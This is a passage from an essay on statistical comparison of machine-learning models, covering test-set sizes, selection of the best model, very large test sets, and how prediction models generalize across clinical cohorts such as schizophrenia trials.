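The 86% is the share of papers whose probability of a false claim exceeds the threshold, not the share of claims that are false. If every paper had a 20% probability of a false claim, all of them would exceed the threshold, but about four in five claims would still be true.

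Segmentation papers did better despite their small test sets because a Dice score summarises thousands of pixels, while the classification of an image is only right or wrong. Even so, Christodoulou and colleagues calculated that supporting a lead of .01 would take a test set about eight times the median size for classification and ten times for segmentation.

### Agreement between models and the number of test cases

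The number of cases needed depends heavily on how often the two models disagree. Score a case as 1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. If the models disagree in this sense on a share ψ of cases and the true gap in accuracy is δ, the variance of the score is ψ when there is no gap and ψ − δ² when there is. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, this gives:

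n = (1.96√ψ + .84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The table applies this to a gap of two percentage points. Agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong.

| Agreement | Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 9% | 3,920 |
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1,960 |
| 97.5% | 2.25% | .25% | 490 |

The gap is the same in each row, but when the classifiers agree less, each has more wins over the other, and these extra wins cancel out while making the result noisier. Halving the disagreement roughly halves the number of cases needed.

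Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) reached similar numbers by simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. At 90% agreement, 500 cases gave a power of only about .25, and 2,000 gave nearly .8. At 97.5% agreement, 500 cases were enough. Low power also exaggerates the gaps that do reach significance. With 500 cases and 90% agreement, a significant result would on average show a gap of almost four points when the true gap was two.

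A researcher who doesn't know in advance how often two diagnostic tests will agree can still set limits on how often they disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* sets the minimum at the difference between their accuracies and the maximum at the rate that independent errors would produce. For accuracies of 90% and 88%, the tests would disagree on between 2% and 19.6% of cases, so the study needs between 390 and 3,840 cases.

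Pilot data can narrow this range if the numbers are consistent. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* describes a comparison of four models that diagnose patients, planned from 30 pilot cases. The planned sample size of 156 cases was based on a gap of 18 points. But in the pilot, the specialised model was right and the control model wrong on seven cases, and the reverse was true on four, which is a gap of 10 points. With the plan's correction for six comparisons, the formula above gives about 440 cases for that gap.

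### Choosing the best of many models

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the two models before seeing the test results. If the researcher tries several models on the test set and reports the best one, its score will usually be too high.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each classifies the same 500 images. The standard deviation of an observed accuracy is √(.9 × .1/500), or 1.34 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best model's score averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true value and the second best's averages 1.00 above it, which gives expected scores of 92.1% and 91.3%. The best model therefore leads by .7 points on average, even though all ten are equally accurate. The median lead in the MICCAI papers was only one point.

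Agreement reduces this effect. If any two of the ten models agree on 90% of images, the expected scores are 91.5% and 91.0%.

Testing many models also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher compares each of ten new models with an older one that is equally good. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the new model's favour, but the chance that at least one of the ten is significant is about 14%, allowing for the shared baseline. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of models tried fixes this, provided the count includes those left out of the paper.

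Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, calculated how much the best score in a public competition can overstate a classifier's true performance. If 1,000 classifiers each guess 20 coin flips, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right. With 1,000 independent classifiers of 90% accuracy and 3,000 test cases, the best one scores 91.7% on average. The gap is much larger when events are rare. In a simulation with 3,000 cases but only 51 events, the classifiers had a true AUC of .90, but the best AUC averaged .956.

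A correction for multiple tests adjusts the p-value but leaves the winner's score inflated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the score with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a smaller set of test tasks, pick the winner on that set, and measure how much higher it scores there than on all the tasks. They then rescale this excess to the full number of tasks.

Two of 173 models tied for the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Both scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

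Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the model on validation data and using the test set once. In many imaging papers, they may not have done this. Christodoulou and colleagues counted a set labelled "validation" as the test set when a paper had no separate test set, so some of the winning models may have been chosen from many because they performed best on those same images.

### Large test sets and small differences

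A very large test set creates the opposite problem, because it can make a trivial difference significant. The table compares two hypothetical studies.

| Test images | Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Gap in accuracy | McNemar p | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 20 | 2.0 points | .16 | −.8 to 4.8 points |
| 100,000 | 1,100 | 900 | .2 points | < .00001 | .1 to .3 points |

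The second result is highly significant, but the new model gets only one more image right in every 500. The first isn't significant, yet the gain could be nearly five points. The intervals show this, but judged by the p-values alone, the second model would look more promising.

*Camyla* (2026) describes a system that automates research on medical image segmentation. It reports signed-rank tests only for the system's 40 winning experiments, 70% of which were significant on at least one of two measures. For three-dimensional scans, the tests treated each slice as a separate pair, giving hundreds to thousands of pairs per dataset. Slices from one patient are not independent, so the p-values are probably too small even before accounting for the selection of winning experiments.

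Some segmentation papers now report the size of the difference as well. *3D-EMCAD* (2026) gives the median difference in Dice score beside each signed-rank p-value for 369 brain scans, because a detectable difference might not matter in practice.

A confidence interval should describe the same quantity as the test. In *BruNet* (2026), a study of bruise segmentation, one comparison was significant in the signed-rank test although the interval for the median difference included zero. This can happen because the signed-rank test is sensitive to the pseudo-median of the differences, which can differ from their median. A Hodges–Lehmann interval would match the test better. A claim about average Dice scores needs an interval for the mean difference.

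André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, studied 24 imaging tasks and found that a reliable confidence interval can take from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices for approval.

An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher sets a margin and tests two null hypotheses, that the new model is better by at least the margin and that it is worse by at least the margin. Rejecting both means the difference lies inside the margin. In the example with 100,000 images, the two models differ significantly but are equivalent for a margin of one point.

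*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) requires the researcher to fix the margin before the experiment. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, instead reports the smallest margin the data support. For the 100,000 images, that would be 0.27 points. Reporting the smallest margin avoids an arbitrary choice, but readers still have to decide whether 0.27 points matters to them.

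### Limits of the study

The main weakness of Christodoulou and colleagues' estimate is the assumed congruence. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of cases, so the study replaces the median congruence of .67, which is impossible for them, with the nearest possible value, .79. At that value, the models never err on the same image. With 500 images, this assumption gives a 31% probability of a false claim.

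Real models usually share many errors. For these two accuracies, a formula that Card and colleagues fitted to language benchmarks predicts about 93% agreement, while the study's rule implies 79%. With 93% agreement, the probability is about 20%.

The rule has the opposite effect on weak models. For accuracies of 60% and 59%, the nearest possible value is .59, at which the second model is never right when the first is wrong. The probability of a false claim from the same one-point lead on 500 images is then only 1.6%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the upper and lower quartiles of congruence and reached the same conclusions, but the substitution also affects many of those values.

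I think the main finding still holds. With a one-point lead on 500 images, the probability falls below 5% only if the models disagree on seven images or fewer. The share of papers above 30% is much less certain, because a plausible change in how often the models agree lowers the probability in the example from 31% to 20%.

The sample is also limited to one year of one conference, and only half the papers gave enough information for the estimate. The method doesn't adjust for choosing the best of many models, and it ignores variation between cohorts by treating the test images as a random sample of future ones.

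It also ignores the randomness of training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, largely reproduced the original results, then added variation from each model's random seed, with a standard deviation of one point. A one-point lead then has a 24% probability of being false even with unlimited test data. They concluded that a convincing lead must exceed about three points. Their estimate of the variation comes from test sets of 16 to 188 cases, so it may be too high for larger ones. Seed variation also matters only for claims about learning procedures.

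The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where several of the original researchers work, has turned the method into an online tool, the *False claims estimator*. The tool takes each model's result on every test case, so it can measure congruence instead of assuming it. It supports only accuracy and Dice scores. An accompanying page, *How does it work?*, describes the 5% threshold as dependent on context.

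MICCAI asks reviewers in its 2026 *Reviewer Guidelines* whether a paper reports uncertainty and a proper statistical analysis, with p-values as the example. It asked the same questions in 2025, so the questions are not a response to the study.

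## Schizophrenia trials and the limits of one cohort

A researcher can choose two models in advance, use a large test set only once, avoid picking a winner from many candidates, and still not know whether the result holds beyond the cohort that supplied the patients. Schizophrenia research is a good place to test this because several drug trials recorded the same measurements and rated symptoms on the same scale.

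*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials that randomly assigned patients to an antipsychotic drug or a placebo. Two trials covered adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three covered adults in a first episode, older adults, and teenagers. The trials enrolled 1,962 patients at 194 sites, and 1,513 of them had symptom ratings after four weeks. The models predicted remission at four weeks, defined as having no core symptom worse than mild, from 217 variables that included symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment. They were elastic nets, which are regressions that combine the lasso and ridge penalties.

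The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that guesses scores .5.

| Test data | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | .72 | .66 to .77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | .60 | .56 to .67 | 3 of 5 |
| Each of the other trials | .54 | .48 to .61 | 3 of 20 |
| The fifth trial, after training on the other four | .54 | .50 to .58 | 2 of 5 |

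The pattern was similar with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. Patients with the same diagnosis may differ too much between trials, and the trials may not have recorded the variables that matter, such as social circumstances. Outcomes may also depend on the recruitment rules and treatment protocol, which are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on one trial cannot learn their effect.

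### Too many predictors, or trials that differ

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*. With 217 predictors and at most about 1,400 training patients, a model can fit so much noise that it fails on any new patients, even those from the same trials.

They pooled 18 placebo-controlled trials, with 4,634 patients who had outcome data, and divided the patients at random, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. An elastic net with 33 predictors, mostly symptom ratings, had a balanced accuracy of .58. Adding 184 columns of random numbers lowered it to .54, the same as in the 2024 study. Adding 104 such columns to random forests lowered their balanced accuracy from .61 to .53. With the elastic net, all five of Chekroud and colleagues' results for left-out trials fell within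 the range that random splits produced.

Some evidence also suggests that the trials differ little. Hieronymus and colleagues left out each of the 18 trials in turn and tested a combination of five kinds of model on it. The results for two trials fell outside the 95% range for random splits, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. Balanced accuracy was .68 on three further trials without a placebo group, higher than the .63 on patients from the original 18.

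The objection doesn't rule out differences between trials, as Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge. Their ranges are wide because some test sets are small (the trial of older adults had only 99 patients with outcomes). Excess predictors should also hurt cross-validation within a trial, so they don't fully explain the drop from .60 to .54. Part of that drop may occur because the .60 is too high, since Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 settings on the same folds they used to measure performance. All 21 trials tested risperidone or paliperidone, two related drugs from one manufacturer, so they may be more alike than schizophrenia cohorts in general.

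Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, compared more distant cohorts: 594 people with established schizophrenia from CATIE, an American trial, and 323 people in a first episode from EUFEST, a European one. The CATIE model predicted remission at three months with a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in cross-validation and 63.5% in EUFEST. The EUFEST model scored 62.4% in cross-validation and 65.7% in CATIE. But models of a different outcome, a 25% reduction in symptoms, failed when tested in the other cohort.

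The probabilities from the CATIE model transferred less well than its yes-or-no decisions. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from .16 to .23, and the model overestimated the risk of not recovering. This is unsurprising, since 68% of the EUFEST patients were in remission at three months, compared with only 31% of the CATIE patients. Balanced accuracy can miss this kind of error, but the Brier score includes it.

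Other psychiatric studies have had mixed results. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* (2025) reports that models for people at high risk of psychosis stayed above chance on an independent dataset but lost accuracy. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (2023) found no such loss among 6,452 patients of three Dutch organisations, with an AUC between .77 and .80 both within each organisation and across them. The organisations provided the same type of care in the same country and collected similar routine data, which probably helped.

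### From one model's accuracy to the gap between two

All these studies examine whether a single model keeps its accuracy. A signed-rank test on residuals compares two models, and the difference between them may be more stable because any difficulty they share cancels out.

It can also vary a great deal. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) compared five classifiers that detect depression from brain scans. It trained them on 16 sites and tested them on the seventeenth, holding out each site in turn. The table gives the accuracy of three of the classifiers at four sites. EH-BrainGNN is the study's proposed neural network, and the linear support vector machine separates the two groups with a flat boundary.

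| Site | Lasso | Linear support vector machine | EH-BrainGNN | Lasso minus linear | EH-BrainGNN minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .56 | .62 | .63 | −.06 | +.01 |
| 2 | .53 | .43 | .80 | +.10 | +.37 |
| 3 | .71 | .63 | .88 | +.08 | +.25 |
| 4 | .67 | .72 | .75 | −.05 | +.03 |

A researcher with data only from site 1 would prefer the linear model to lasso, but one with data only from site 2 would prefer lasso. EH-BrainGNN beats the linear model at all four sites, by margins of 1 to 37 percentage points. Some of this variation is sampling error, because accuracy estimates from small sites are noisy.

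### What a p-value from one cohort depends on

A signed-rank p-value measures how surprising the paired differences would be if the researcher drew more patients from the same source. At least four features of that source would be the same in every draw.

**Case mix** is the distribution of patient characteristics and outcomes. The Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the leg, was designed for outpatients. It ranked hospital patients by risk only slightly better than chance, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023).

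A change in the event rate alone can reverse a comparison. In the earlier example, A predicts .2 for everyone, B predicts .1, and their expected Brier scores are equal when the true risk is 15%. B's expected score is better by .01 in a cohort with a risk of 10%, and A's is better by the same amount when the risk is 20%.

**Measurement** covers both the predictors and the outcome. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of .78. The AUC fell to .67 when researchers matched the patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics, and to .52 when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model. A network that picks up such clues could easily beat one that doesn't, but only in hospitals where the same clues predict fractures.

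The period matters because patients and treatments change. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Over ten years in Great Britain and Ireland, its predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a test of ranking would have missed this growing overestimate.

Sites differ in local habits, such as which patients get a blood test and when. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, define a site as a location in both time and space. They argue that people should normally expect a model to do worse at a new site.

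### A formula for variation between cohorts

A simple model separates the two kinds of variation. For patient i in cohort j, write the paired difference as:

dᵢⱼ = δ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here δ is the average difference over all cohorts of interest, and a positive value favours B, as before. The term uⱼ is the amount by which cohort j departs from that average, with variance τ². The term εᵢⱼ is the patient's own departure from the cohort's average, with variance σ². If these terms are independent, the mean difference in one cohort of n patients has variance:

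τ² + σ²/n

Adding patients from the same cohort shrinks only the second term of the variance τ² + σ²/n, where τ is the standard deviation of the true difference in Brier score across cohorts and σ is the standard deviation of the per-patient differences within a cohort. Suppose σ = .2, τ = .02, n = 10,000, and the observed difference in Brier score is .01 in B's favour. For a claim about this cohort, the standard error is .2/√10,000 = .002, so the difference is 5 standard errors from zero. For a claim about cohorts in general, the standard error is √(.0004 + .000004) = .0201, so the difference is only about .5 standard errors from zero. If the per-patient differences were normally distributed, the signed-rank test would give a z of about 4.9, which also applies only to this cohort.

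The table shows the two standard errors for different cohort sizes. The last column is the probability that a t-test in one cohort is significant at the 5% level when δ is zero.

| Patients in the cohort | Standard error, this cohort | Standard error, cohorts in general | Significant results when δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | .0200 | .0283 | 17% |
| 1,000 | .0063 | .0210 | 55% |
| 10,000 | .0020 | .0201 | 85% |
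| 1,000,000 | .0002 | .0200 | 98% |

As with learning procedures, these significant results are mostly correct about the cohort but are false positives about δ. Half of them would favour A.

A cohort of 10,000 carries as much information about δ as 100 patients from 100 different cohorts. Even if δ is .01, A would be the better model in about 31% of cohorts, assuming that uⱼ is normally distributed.

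A τ of .02 is plausible for models that predict different levels of risk. If A's probability is .1 higher than B's for every patient and the predictions don't change, each 10-point rise in the event rate moves the difference in Brier scores by .02 in A's favour. Remission rates in the five schizophrenia trials ranged from 24% to 47%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, which alone would give a τ of about .017. Two models with similar predictions would have a much smaller τ, and so a smaller penalty for using one cohort.

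### How to estimate the variation

We can't estimate τ from one cohort because uⱼ is the same for all its patients. We can estimate the sum δ + uⱼ but can't separate its two terms. Dividing the cohort at random doesn't help, since both halves have the same uⱼ. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call it a misnomer to describe two such halves as independent. Bootstrap samples and cross-validation folds have the same limitation.

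External validation tests the models on people from a different source than the training data. Collins and colleagues distinguish temporal validation, which uses a later or earlier period in a similar setting, from geographical validation, which uses other centres. Estimating the standard deviation τ requires at least two cohorts, and with only two the estimate is very rough.

In many fields, studies rarely test a model outside the cohort used to build it. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviewed 169 studies and found 17 that tested a model at other places or institutions, four that used an independent cohort, and none that used a separate time period. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (2026) found independent samples in 2 of 68 studies.

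If a dataset covers several sites, researchers can leave out one site at a time, as in the depression study, and compare the two procedures on the site left out. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation and prefer it to holding back one site permanently, because the final model can then use all the data. If the two models are already trained, researchers can calculate the mean paired difference at each new site without retraining.

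The sites should differ as much as the places where people will use the model. Coutts and colleagues also tested the CATIE model on 83 patients from seven held-out CATIE sites, where its balanced accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 63.5% in EUFEST. The held-out sample is small, but sites in the same trial share a protocol and a period, so they may vary less than separate trials do.

Random-effects pooling combines the per-cohort differences. Each cohort contributes its mean difference d̄ⱼ and the squared standard error vⱼ of that mean. The pooled estimate weights each cohort by:

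wⱼ = 1/(vⱼ + τ²)

When τ is large, all cohorts get nearly equal weight, however many patients they have. When τ is zero, the weights depend only on precision, as if all the patients came from one population.

Suppose six cohorts of 1,000 patients each have σ = .2, and the differences in Brier score are +.010, −.012, +.035, +.018, −.005 and +.026.

1. The mean of the six differences is .012, and their variance is .000326.
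2. Sampling error accounts for σ²/n = .00004 of that variance. The remainder, .000286, is the estimate of τ², so τ is about .017.
3. The standard error of the pooled difference is √(.000326/6) = .0074. A t-test with five degrees of freedom gives p = .16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −.007 to .031.
4. The 95% prediction interval, a range for the true difference in a new cohort, is −.039 to .063.

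Treating the 6,000 patients as one cohort would give a z of about 4.6. A signed-rank test on the six cohort means, which is Demšar's design with cohorts in place of datasets, gives p = .22.

The prediction interval is the most useful of these results for someone working in a seventh cohort. For example, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The average ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.02, almost perfect. But the prediction interval ran from .38 to 2.72, so in a new population the model might predict less than half the true number of cases or more than twice as many.

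The prediction interval can be wide even when the average is precise. Riley and colleagues pooled data from 364 general practices for QRISK2, a heart disease model. The average AUC was .83, with a confidence interval of .826 to .833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was .76 to .88.

Pooling assumes that the cohorts resemble a random sample of those the claim covers, and with only five or six cohorts the estimate of τ is imprecise. Adding cohorts helps much more than enlarging them. With σ = .2 and τ = .02, an average difference of .01 would reach significance with 31 cohorts of 100 patients (3,100 in total) if τ were known, but not with one cohort of a million.

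### Local decisions and "validated" models

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is validated once and for all. Populations and measurements vary between places and change over time, so one external validation is only a "snapshot". They cite a model for deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts. Its average AUC was .77, with a prediction interval of .63 to .87. Even good results in dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next one. They also question journals that require every new model to have an external validation, since researchers may then report a single favourable result.

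Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) agree in *Targeted validation* that "validated" means nothing without a stated population, but they draw a more practical conclusion. Their example is T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use T-MACS, the relevant evidence is how well the model performs on that hospital's patients. Results from Australia and New Zealand add little. If the training data came from Hospital A, careful internal validation may be enough, provided the sample was large and the researchers corrected for overfitting. Hospital B in London would need its own evidence.

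The variance formula supports this argument. Hospital A needs to know δ + uⱼ for its own patients, and δ alone is of little use to it. The standard error is then σ/√n, so the gap of 5 standard errors in the 10,000-patient example is correct. Hospital A can confidently choose classifier B over classifier A, but a paper recommending classifier B to every hospital can't rely on the same data.

Matsumoto, Nohara and colleagues (2023) made a local comparison of this kind in *Temporal Generalizability of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium*. They trained three models on 6,497 surgical patients at one Japanese hospital before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on 5,366 patients there during it. XGBoost and lasso both had an AUC of .88, and a logistic regression with a few predictors had .86. This is useful evidence for that hospital if it wants a model that is easy to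 run. Because the study tested the models in a later period but at the same hospital, the gap between them might be larger elsewhere.

Smaller hospitals often lack the data for a local comparison. Detecting a difference of .01 with σ = .2 and 80% power takes about 3,100 patients with known outcomes. A hospital with fewer can combine its result with those from elsewhere. If many other cohorts have established δ, the best estimate for the hospital gives a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) to its own mean difference and the rest to δ. With τ = .02, the hospital's own result gets a weight of one half for 100 patients and 99% for 10,000.

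A local result also goes out of date. Sperrin and colleagues point out that a hospital always uses a model after validating it, so time passes between the two even when the place is the same. Using the model can also change the data, because doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the event. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend checking performance before local use, monitoring it afterwards, and updating the model when its probabilities drift. To keep checking a choice between two models, the hospital would need to keep recording predictions from the rejected model as well as the one it uses.
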